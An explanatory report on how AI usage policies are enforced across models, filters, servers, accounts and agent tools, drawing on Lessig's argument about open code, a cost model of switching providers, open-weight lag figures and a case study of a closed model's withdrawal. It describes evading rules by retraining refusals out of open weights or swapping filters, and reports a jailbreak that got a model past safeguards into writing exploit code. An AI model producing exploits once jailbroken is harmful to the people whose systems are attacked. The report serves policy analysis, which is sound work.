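# Enforcing AI usage policies when models, tools and agents can be replaced

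## The parts of an AI system and the rules on its use

A usage policy is a provider's set of rules on what people may use its AI model or service for. Many companies call it an acceptable use policy. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions, on subjects ranging from weapons to plagiarism. Such rules are easier to write than to enforce, because an AI system has several parts, different parties often control them, and a user who objects to a rule attached to one part can sometimes replace that part. How effectively a policy restricts a user therefore depends on who controls each part and how much the user needs that part.

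### An agent that pays invoices

A firm might have an AI agent pay its bills. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it take actions as well as answer questions. Eight components take part when this agent opens suppliers' emailed invoices, compares each with the firm's purchase orders, and tells the bank to pay.

The model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted and that hold what the model has learned. They are stored as an ordinary file, which can be small enough to fit on a memory stick. The smaller of the two models that OpenAI released for download in August 2025 has 20.9 billion weights, takes up 12.8 gibibytes and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

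Late in training, the developer teaches the model to decline certain requests, such as a request for a forged invoice. This tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, not in a separate component, so copying the weights file copies it too, and further training can weaken or erase it.

Filters are programs separate from the model's weights, often small models themselves, that scan what goes into the model and what comes out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes them as valuable but trivial to disable for anyone who has a copy of the model. The server is the machine that loads the weights and computes the replies, and in practice its operator decides whether to use filters. The operator can also record every request. User accounts connect those requests to a customer through a password or access key, a payment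 method and sometimes an identity check.

The remaining components are on the firm's side. Agent software, which developers also call a harness, is the program around the model that gives it instructions, memory and permissions. Tools are the programs the agent can call to act. In this example, they are an email reader, the accounting database and a payment function. The payment function uses an outside service, the bank, which has its own rules and legal duties.

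Suppose a dishonest employee asks the agent to create and pay an invoice from a supplier that does not exist. The fraud could fail at half a dozen places. The agent software adds the firm's standing instructions and sends the request to the server under the firm's account. A filter may block it, or the model may refuse. If neither happens, the model replies with an instruction to call the payment function with a certain payee and amount. The agent software checks that instruction against any limits the firm has set, the tool passes the order to the bank, and the bank pays or holds the money.

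### Who controls each component

Who could make it fail depends on how the firm obtained its model. With a closed model, the firm uses the model only through the provider's service and never holds the weights. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights, sometimes under licence terms. In a decentralised network, many independent parties run or train a model together, and none of them can stop it alone. For instance, each might hold a few of the model's layers and pass its results to the next participant.

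| Component | Closed service | Open-weight model the firm runs itself | Decentralised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider | Firm, for its own copy | Every participant that holds a copy or a part |
| Trained-in refusals | Provider, which can change them at any time | Developer until release; the firm afterwards | Developer until release; afterwards anyone able to retrain a copy |
| Filters | Provider; the firm can add its own | Firm, which may run none | Each participant on its own machine; the firm can add its own |
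| Server | Provider, or a cloud company under contract | Firm, or a company that rents it machines | Many participants, none of them decisive |
| User accounts | Provider | Firm, for its own staff only | No single party; there may be no accounts |
| Agent software | Firm, unless the provider supplies it | Firm | Firm |
| Tools | Firm and the tools' makers | Firm and the tools' makers | Firm and the tools' makers |
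| Outside services | Bank | Bank | Bank |

Control of the weights, refusals, filters, server and accounts changes hands between the first column and the second, while control of the agent software, the tools and the bank barely changes. A developer that publishes its weights thus gives up most of its control over the system at once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion by considering standard precautions. Identity checks on customers, restrictions on inputs and outputs, and oversight of where a model runs all depend on the developer controlling the interface between the users and the model. When OpenAI released its open-weight models, it warned that some businesses would have to add their own safeguards to match the protections built into its hosted services.

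The firm may still have good reasons to prefer the second column. Invoices contain bank details and prices, and a firm that runs the model on its own machines doesn't have to send them to anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists this control over sensitive data as a benefit of open weights, along with cheaper research and easier adaptation to neglected languages.

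Real arrangements often don't fit neatly into three columns. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came from a 2024 workshop held by the non-profit Partnership on AI and the code-hosting company GitHub, distinguishes between the model's original provider, the adapters who retrain it, the services that host it and the developers who build applications on it. Each has some means of control. When a single company fills all these roles, it is easier to tell who is responsible, but outsiders can see less and that company makes more of the decisions.

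### Degrees of openness

Between a model that nobody outside the company can touch and one that is public in every detail lie several intermediate settings. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access:

1. The developer keeps the model entirely to itself.
2. Users reach it through one application, such as a chatbot.
3. Users' own programs can send it requests through an API, an interface between programs.
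4. Users can also train it further through the API, while the weights stay with the developer.
5. Anyone can download the weights.
6. Anyone can download the weights, training data and code, subject to restrictions on use.
7. All of these are available with no restriction on use.

Most models that journalists call "open source" stop at level five, since their developers keep the training data and code private. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Unbundling AI Openness*, object to any single ladder: data, weights, source code, documentation and infrastructure can each be more or less open, in many combinations. For most policy questions they have a point. For the enforcement of usage rules, though, one step outweighs the others, and it is the step from level four to level five. Publishing documentation gives outsiders something to inspect; publishing weights gives them a working copy. The step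 also runs in one direction only, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. (Published data and training code do add something, since a well-funded outsider could use them to build the model again without its restrictions.)

Levels two to four usually involve what *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named structured access, in which the developer lets people use a model's capabilities without giving them what they would need to alter or rebuild it. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may do what with the model. They can be built into the software, such as a trained-in refusal, or be procedural, such as vetting customers before granting access. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting around the use controls by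 retraining the model or making another. A provider can attempt both kinds on software that runs on the customer's machine, but Shevlane argues that a cloud service suits them far better, because the customer has no copy to tamper with and the provider can withdraw a capability that proves dangerous.

Developers can also combine the levels over time or by audience. For models of intermediate risk, Tse and colleagues recommend a staged release or a download limited to approved users. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tying the degree of openness to demonstrated safety. However, any approved user who downloads a model can pass the file on.

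### What a usage policy is, and what it is not

A usage policy applies to people. Klyman explains that it becomes binding when the developer writes it into the terms of service that customers accept or the licence that accompanies a model. A usage policy is easy to confuse with three other things.

A model's licence is a legal permission to copy, run and change its weights. It may also contain rules on use. OpenAI published its open-weight models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, and put its rules on use in a separate policy.

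Law also restricts how AI systems may be used, whether or not a provider has adopted it as a rule. It still applies when the user changes models. An employee who pays a fictitious supplier commits fraud whatever software they use. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) state that the company's rules do not replace legal requirements. Law can also regulate the policies themselves. According to Klyman, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies but not to enforce them, while China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to act against illegal uses with warnings, limits and suspensions.

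The behaviour a model learns in training is separate from the rules on its use. OpenAI covers the two in different documents, with usage policies for what people do and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) for how the model should respond. The *Model Spec* acknowledges that OpenAI's models do not yet fully match its description, so a model may refuse something the policy permits or go along with something it forbids. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, allows for the first kind of error in its *Usage Policy*, which says that being blocked does not in itself mean the user broke a rule.

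Because OpenAI and Anthropic word their rules differently, the invoice agent might need a human approver under OpenAI's policy but not under Anthropic's. OpenAI forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, including financial activities, without human review. Whether a routine payment to a supplier is "high-stakes" depends on whether it materially affects some person's interests, which is open to argument. Anthropic requires review by a qualified person for investment advice, tax advice and credit decisions that concern an individual, but exempts business operations that do not advise or decide about a specific person. An ordinary supplier's invoice seems to fall under the exemption. Neither provider could train a human review requirement into the weights, because it concerns what the firm's staff do after the model has replied.

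### Four acts of enforcement

Klyman found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies. The word "enforcement" also covers different activities. Partnership on AI sorts safeguards into those that prevent, detect and respond. This report divides the response in two, because the enforcer needs to know whom to act against and have some means of acting. That gives four acts: preventing a forbidden use, detecting it, attributing it to someone, and sanctioning that person or firm.

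**Preventing** a use requires control of something the request or the action must pass through, such as the provider's filter, a spending limit in the agent software or a hold at the bank. With trained-in refusals, the developer needs control only while training the model, which then refuses on anybody's machine until somebody trains the refusal away. The human-review rule has to take effect in the agent software or the payment tool, both of which belong to the firm the rule is supposed to restrain.

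**Detecting** a use usually requires access to the server's records. A single request is often not enough, because users can split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over separate conversations, as Bengio and colleagues describe. The enforcer must then be able to link the pieces. Even the provider of a closed model sees only part of the use. It can read the text of the fictitious invoice but cannot tell whether the supplier exists, while the bank sees the payee and the amount but not the conversation that led to them. The developer of an open-weight model sees neither the conversation nor the payment, and has to rely on reports from others or on publicly posted copies.

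**Attributing** a use requires records that connect activity to an identity. In the example, the provider's account records identify the firm, but identifying the employee requires the firm's own logs, and therefore its cooperation. Without accounts, technical marks can identify a model but not a person. A watermark in a text can point to the model that produced it, and a fingerprint in the weights can point to the model from which a modified copy descends, but modification can remove both. Providers can also loosen restrictions for customers they have identified. Anthropic, for example, lets users in certain fields, including cybersecurity, apply for adjusted safeguards through verification programmes.

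**Sanctioning** requires the power to withhold something the offender still wants. Anthropic's policy provides for warnings, slower or limited service, suspension and termination. The provider of a closed model can also withdraw it from all users at once, without identifying who misused it. None of these measures affects downloaded copies. OpenAI acknowledged that once it had released its open weights, it could not add protections or revoke access. A website that distributes models can delete one, which deters casual users, but existing copies keep working. The developer's remaining option is to sue the offenders, whom it would first have to find.

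Cutting off an account also has limits. A firm that loses access to one provider keeps its agent software, tools and bank, and needs only a replacement model. How much the sanction affects the firm depends on what the replacement costs and how well it does the work.

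## What makes a component substitutable

Substitutability is how cheaply, and with how little loss, a user can replace a component through which a rule is enforced. A firm that can replace its model cheaply has little to fear from losing the old one. *The Limits in Open Code* (Lessig, 1999) used the same idea to explain why open source software would make the internet harder to govern.

### Lessig's argument

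The argument runs from three premises to a conclusion:

1. A government can regulate what people do online by regulating the code they use, meaning the software and hardware that determine what is possible there.
2. Regulated code restrains only the people who run it.
3. Users of open code can see an unwanted module and exchange it for another. Users of closed code will struggle to find it, let alone remove it.
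4. Therefore, the more of the software in use is open, the less a government can regulate through it.

The first premise had only recently become respectable. Lessig recalls that three years earlier, the common view was that law could not regulate the internet at all. The academics Joel Reidenberg and Pamela Samuelson disagreed. Reidenberg pointed out that software already regulated people online, and that programmers could rewrite it to serve other values. Samuelson argued that the American government was already threatening to reshape the software indirectly, through changes to copyright law. Together, their views imply that a clever government will put pressure on whoever writes the code instead of on individuals.

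Whether people keep running regulated code depends on the kind of rule it implements. A coordinating standard, such as driving on the right, makes an activity possible, and hardly anyone wants to break it. A regulating standard, such as a speed limit, restricts what people do within the activity, and plenty of them would break it if they could. Lessig's computing example of a coordinating standard is TCP/IP, the convention that lets machines exchange data over the internet, and his example of a regulating standard is a cap on how much space each user may fill on a shared server. Usage policies consist largely of regulating standards. AI systems also have coordinating standards, such as the format of a model's tool calls, and these can make usage policies easier to escape because more replacements will fit when more developers share a format.

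Lessig's main example came from another speaker at the conference where he presented the argument. The French government wanted the browser maker Netscape to alter SSL, the protocol that encrypted traffic between browsers and websites, so that the state could decrypt it. Netscape reportedly answered that there was very little it could do. It had opened the browser's source code, which the Mozilla organisation now maintained, and anyone could download and modify it. If Netscape had added a French version of SSL, users could have put an ordinary version back. If France had asked before the code was open, users would have found the change much harder to identify and disable. Lessig concedes in a footnote that Netscape was also limited because SSL was an open standard it did not control. The story illustrates the argument more than it tests it, because Lessig reports no French version that users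 went on to reject.

Lessig also limits the claim to applications, the programs at the ends of the network, because the internet's basic protocols are coordinating standards with little influence on what people do. Even among applications, closing the code does not always help a government, since some programs, such as solitaire, are no use for regulating people. He favours a mix of open and closed code, much as societies mix private property with commons.

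Lessig's most important qualification concerns digital certificates, which verify that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular person. If many people carried and used them online, Lessig writes, local governments' power to regulate the internet could increase fundamentally, whether the certificate software was open or closed. He does not explain the mechanism in detail, but it is easy to infer. A user can rewrite the program that presents a certificate but cannot forge the certificate. Nor can the user make a website admit visitors without one, because that check runs on somebody else's machine.

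Lessig sees the limit on governments as a good thing and compares it to the separation of powers. His essay's abstract describes open code as a limit on state power. Someone who thinks a particular rule is vital can accept his whole argument and still regret its conclusion.

### From browsers to models

A usage policy usually comes from a company, with or without government backing. This only slightly weakens the argument, because the French government also needed a company to carry out its wishes. The differences between a browser and a model matter more.

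Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code. Lessig contrasts source code with object code, which a computer runs and which looks like gibberish on a screen. Weights are closer to object code. The nearest equivalent of source code would be the training data and the program that turned it into weights, which developers of open-weight models usually keep private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included the training-data information that the standard definition of open source requires.

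A user therefore cannot open the weights file, find the refusal module and delete it. This hardly matters for refusals, because the user can see when the model declines and can train a copy to behave differently without understanding how the weights produce refusals. It matters a good deal for behaviour that a developer wants to hide. If a government persuaded a developer to train a model to write weaker encryption code for certain customers, publishing the weights would not reveal this in the way that publishing source code reveals a spy-enabled version of SSL.

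Retraining a model also takes more skill, data and computing power than swapping one encryption module for another. But few Netscape users could edit the browser's source code either. They relied on someone else to edit it and publish the result. Users of open-weight models can likewise rely on someone else to retrain a model and publish it, although some safeguards take more work to remove than others.

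The biggest difference from Lessig's case is that an AI replacement may be worse than the original, and this can determine whether a user switches. Someone who leaves the best closed model for an open-weight one usually gives up some ability, and may also have to rent or buy powerful hardware. Lessig could ignore quality because a browser with ordinary SSL did everything that one with French SSL would have done.

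What he wrote about certificates needs the least change to apply here. In the invoice example, the bank pays when an identified customer instructs it to, whichever model prepared the instructions. Proposals to give AI agents identifiers would extend these identity checks to other services.

### Three operations

People can get around a provider's rules in at least three ways, each with different requirements.

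| Operation | What the user replaces | What the user needs | What stays in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching provider | The service as a whole: weights, filters, server and account | Another provider that accepts the user and will do the task | The new provider's rules; controls in the tools and outside services |
| Modifying a copy | Behaviour stored in the weights, such as trained-in refusals | The weights, some skill and computing power | Rules of whoever owns the server; controls in the tools and outside services |
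| Exchanging a surrounding component | A filter, the agent software or a tool | Control of the place where it runs, and a replacement that fits | Whatever the other components enforce |

A safeguard can withstand one of these operations but not another. If a developer found a way to make refusals permanent, no one could train them out of a copy, but a firm could still send its request to a different model. The dishonest employee in the invoice example might also combine all three operations by downloading a model, retraining it, and connecting it to the firm's payment tool through agent software with no spending limit.

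Substitutability differs from openness, portability and interoperability, which can make a component easier to replace but don't guarantee that the replacement will do the job. Openness concerns what a developer publishes. Portability is a user's ability to take data, instructions and past records to another system, and interoperability is the ability of parts from different makers to work together. Two closed models from rival companies may be interchangeable for most office work. An open model is not a substitute if it cannot do the task.

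A provider can choose where interoperability stops. Lessig observes that makers of closed programs publish interfaces that let other people's software connect, but that users cannot modify those interfaces. An AI provider can likewise support every tool and agent program while keeping its own filter fixed between the customer and the model.

Whether a model is substitutable also depends on the task. The newsletter Interconnects describes a market in which costs fall dramatically once an openly licensed model can do a given job, while the best closed models keep making more valuable jobs possible. A firm might therefore have fifty candidates for reading invoices but only two for a difficult piece of cryptography, so a provider's refusal to help would matter much more for the cryptography.

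### A simple cost model

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a firm gets $100,000 a year of value from permitted work on a closed model. It also wants to do something the provider forbids. Four quantities describe that choice:

- *v*, the value of the forbidden task if done as well as the present model could do it: $10,000
- *q*, the quality of the alternative as a share of the present model's: 0.9
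- *c*, the cost of switching: $5,000
- *p*, the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the resulting loss: $1,000

If the firm can use only one provider, switching for the forbidden task means moving its permitted work too. It switches when the alternative's total value, minus *c* and *p*, exceeds the value of complying. A firm that can keep both providers needs the alternative only for the forbidden task, so the policy fails to stop it whenever *v* × *q* − *c* − *p* is above zero.

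| | Firm must choose one provider | Firm can keep both |
|---|---|---|
| Value from the alternative | 0.9 × ($100,000 + $10,000) = $99,000 | 0.9 × $10,000 = $9,000 |
| After switching cost and penalty | $93,000 | $3,000 |
| Amount it has to exceed | $100,000 | $0 |
| Outcome | The firm complies | The firm breaks the rule |
| Quality at which the firm is indifferent | About 96% | 60% |

Suppose two firms face the same task, alternative model and penalty. The firm that must choose between its present model and the alternative obeys, while the firm that can keep both does not. The first firm would need an alternative almost as good as its present model, because any shortfall would affect all its ordinary work. The second can accept a much weaker alternative because it still has its present model for that work.

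This changes what a provider gains from having the better product. Suppose the provider improves its service until the permitted work is worth $200,000. The firm that must choose one provider will now leave only for an alternative about 98% as good. The improvement doesn't change the decision of the firm with two providers, because the forbidden task still earns it $3,000.

Detection is also harder when a customer uses two providers than when it leaves altogether, because the original account stays active and its records contain only permitted work. If the only penalty were losing that account, the firm would have to do its $100,000 of permitted work on a model 90% as good, losing $10,000 a year, excluding the cost of moving. To cancel out the $4,000 that the forbidden task earns before any penalty, the provider would have to catch the firm at least 40% of the time without seeing the task.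 Other parties are better placed to detect it because the second provider sees the request, the bank sees the payment, and the police can investigate both.

The sums also show why a policy that people can evade can still be worth having. Someone who would get $200 of value from a forbidden request will not spend $500 worth of time setting up an alternative, even if nobody would find out. Trained-in refusals and filters can therefore stop a lot of casual misuse while barely hindering a determined user. They are less effective against repeated misuse, because *c* is lower once someone has set up the alternative.

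Quality is the least reliable quantity in the model. An invoice reader that is 90% as accurate may be worth nearly 90% as much, but a software exploit that almost works may be worth nothing. For tasks like the exploit, *q* stays near zero until an alternative becomes capable enough, then jumps. The formula also omits conscience and habit, which are other reasons people follow rules.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

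No benchmark gives *q* for a particular forbidden task. Researchers have instead measured how long open-weight models take to match closed models' scores.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. The average gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The test for catching up was lenient, since the open-weight model had to come out ahead in only 5% of statistical resamplings of the benchmark scores. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. It had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October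 2025.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer figure, based on a different index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

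Raschka's 93-day figure does not show that the gap has narrowed since Epoch AI estimated it at four months. Raschka compares scores directly, so Epoch AI's six-month figure is the fairer comparison, though the two indices contain different tests. The lag also depends on the day it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since, as it will until a better open-weight model appears. For earlier flagship releases, Raschka puts the lag at launch at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1.

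Both estimates may be too short, because a comparison of public models misses whatever laboratories have not released. Epoch AI adds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of roughly four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones. This large difference matters because most real work, like the private tests, is unfamiliar to the model.

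The lag also varies with the kind of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, reports a lag of about seven months on a test of spatial reasoning that uses photographs of furniture assembly. Many usage policies are strictest on cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performs about as well in that field as closed models did six to seven months earlier. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and found that it matched a closed model from four months before on narrow tasks and one from seven months before on longer simulated attacks. AISI's earlier internal evaluations had measured a gap of six to ten months. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release,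 but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

The lag between closed and open-weight models measures how long a provider's refusal can keep people from doing a task, but only if the task requires one of the newest closed models and every rival with an equally good model also forbids it. On these figures, the refusal might then hold for three to ten months before an open-weight model can do the task. If one rival permits the task, users can switch at once. If open-weight models can already do it, the refusal doesn't prevent it, however far ahead the best closed model may be.

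A weaker model can replace a stronger one once it is good enough for the task. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which was half a year behind the frontier in cybersecurity, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. For ordinary work, Mozilla, which campaigns for open source AI, estimated in September 2026 that both open and closed models could handle tasks that take a person up to eight hours. It estimated that only closed models could handle tasks of eight to twelve hours, with open models following about four months later.

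### What people choose on OpenRouter

Benchmarks measure what a replacement can do, but not whether people accept it. The best public evidence on acceptance comes from OpenRouter, a company that offers models from dozens of developers through a single API. Changing models there takes little effort, so the switching cost *c* is low. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 209 billion requests between December 2025 and November 2026 and measures usage in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026.

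But closed models still account for nearly three-quarters of spending. Together, the shares of tokens and spending imply that customers pay roughly eight to ten times as much per token for a closed model as for an open-weight one, presumably because they think it is worth that for some tasks. Customers seem to keep both kinds of model and divide the work between them, although platform-wide totals cannot show whether the same customers use both.

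Token counts also exaggerate how much activity has moved. An agent sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at each step, so the average agent request in October carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's request. OpenRouter attributes 79% of November's tokens to agents, but only 21% of that month's requests. A few agents rereading long files on a cheap model can use more tokens than many people asking questions of an expensive one.

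A single model can also shift the total. In the week to 7 December, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* put a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first with 77.8 trillion tokens, about six times as many as the runner-up. Customers also move quickly. Hy4 Flash, from the Chinese company Tencent, was new to the same rankings' monthly list and third on it, but its weekly use had just fallen by 65%.

OpenRouter cautions that it isn't the whole market. Its customers chose a service that makes comparison easy, while many firms buy directly from one provider or use whatever comes with their office software. Vercel's AI Gateway, a similar service, shows the same trend with a smaller figure. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that open-weight models handled 56% of the tokens on Vercel's service in August 2026.

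These figures establish that many developers find open-weight models good enough for real work and will move to them quickly. The figures don't show that anyone changed models to escape a rule. Price alone could explain the movement, since the average price per token on OpenRouter fell by 84% between January and late November. Most of these developers still don't run a model themselves. They send their requests through OpenRouter to a company that runs the model on its own servers and could filter the requests or refuse the customer.

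## Control by an operator that runs the whole system

A company that runs the model, filters, accounts and interface is a whole-system operator, because its users cannot change any of them. Anthropic and OpenAI are whole-system operators for their closed models.

### One request through a closed service

Suppose a security engineer at the firm with the invoice agent wants to know whether its payment software is safe. The engineer asks Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, to find a flaw in the code and write a program that exploits it. The engineer's purpose is innocent, but a thief could send an identical request.

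The firm first needs an account, which Anthropic can refuse to open. Anthropic asks customers for identity documents or proof of business status only in a few cases, such as access to certain capabilities. OpenAI has similar checks for some models and features, described in *API Organization Verification*. Checks are stricter for riskier capabilities. Security researchers who want the cyber capabilities that OpenAI withholds from ordinary accounts must show government ID and, since 1 September 2026, log in with a passkey stored in hardware, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

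The account also determines which rules apply. Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. The general public got Fable 5, which has strong safeguards. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies got Mythos 5, which has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, through a programme called Project Glasswing. An engineer at one of those companies would probably get the exploit, but the engineer at the invoice firm, who has Fable 5, probably won't.

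The request next passes through classifiers, separate models that Anthropic uses as filters. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a rival model on its answers. When one of them flags a request, the system passes it to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifiers should block both halves of the engineer's request, because searching for vulnerabilities could serve attack or defence and building an exploit is plainly dangerous. They also block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. At launch they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions overall, but Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to the older model.

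An operator could make such a switch without telling anyone. In June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic said it would notify users whenever it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

If the classifiers miss a request, the model may still refuse it, and the classifiers also check the model's output. Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, and found none. AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can notice an attack before it grows.

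For that purpose, Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days and can look for attacks spread over many requests. A person can then consider the context. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* that its staff review flagged activity because automated systems may miss a user's intent. In the engineer's case, weeks of routine maintenance on the same code would suggest an honest purpose. If the reviewers find a serious violation, OpenAI can disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

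The operator's remaining options affect everyone. It can retrain a classifier, replace the model with another version or withdraw it.

### What the enforcement figures show

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). The table shows this figure alongside those Anthropic published in February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026.

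| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The figures show that an operator can cut off accounts on a huge scale, but they are much weaker evidence about misuse. The total includes accounts banned for breaking Anthropic's commercial terms or regional restrictions as well as its usage policy, and Anthropic doesn't break it down by reason. Anthropic also doesn't report how many accounts it checked or how many violations it missed. One person can also hold thousands of accounts.

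Judging by the last column, Anthropic's mistakes may have grown along with its bans, though more lenient reviewers would produce the same result. The column does not show an error rate, because few people who lose accounts appeal. In early 2026, the number who appealed was only about 3.5% of the number who lost accounts, and someone who can open a new account in minutes has little reason to appeal.

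OpenAI describes using automated detection, user reports, human review, and penalties ranging from warnings to termination in *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). Its *Trust & transparency* page gives no total for banned accounts, but lists 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse. Anthropic made 15,079 in the same period, 12,614 of them from matching uploaded files against known abuse material. These totals don't show which company's users commit more abuse, because the companies have different numbers of users and, as OpenAI notes, several reports can concern one user or one file.

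Governments also request operators' records about users. The page reports that between January and June 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' data and 620 for other information about them.

Individual investigations show more clearly what an operator can and cannot see. In *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), OpenAI describes a Cambodian group that used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams. OpenAI had the conversations, but its investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI also found in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that offenders may use different models at different stages of an operation.

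### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the American government used Anthropic's control over the model for its own purposes. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model past its safeguards, getting it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagreed about how serious this was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic refused and put its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. A person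 close to the company also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, as Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power.

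The order did not restrict American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, but reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day on Anthropic's own services, with the cloud platforms to follow. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the arrangement a fragile truce. By the time Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also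 flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

A closed model can therefore disappear from public use within hours. Nobody had to track down copies or persuade customers to delete them. Export controls on published models have to work through other chokepoints, as Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

But Anthropic could withdraw access from everyone much more easily than from selected users. It didn't know which users were foreign, so it had to cut off Americans too. It could partly restore access on 26 June because a provider can check a list of organisations against its accounts. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), therefore told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to establish users' nationality.

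Identifying foreign persons would be harder than asking for a passport. Under the export rules, a lawful permanent resident of the United States is not a foreign person, so the order might still have allowed someone with a French passport to use Fable 5. Many people also reach a model through another company's product, and only that company could check them. A provider that did collect everyone's nationality and immigration status would hold a sensitive database that it would need only if such an order came again.

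It is less clear what the withdrawal achieved. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order removed Fable 5 but left the ability that had caused the alarm available in other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, although it says that CAISI, the government's own testing centre, agreed that the safeguards were very strong. The tests also covered only the reported technique, so they cannot rule out that a better jailbreak would have unlocked abilities that no other public model had.

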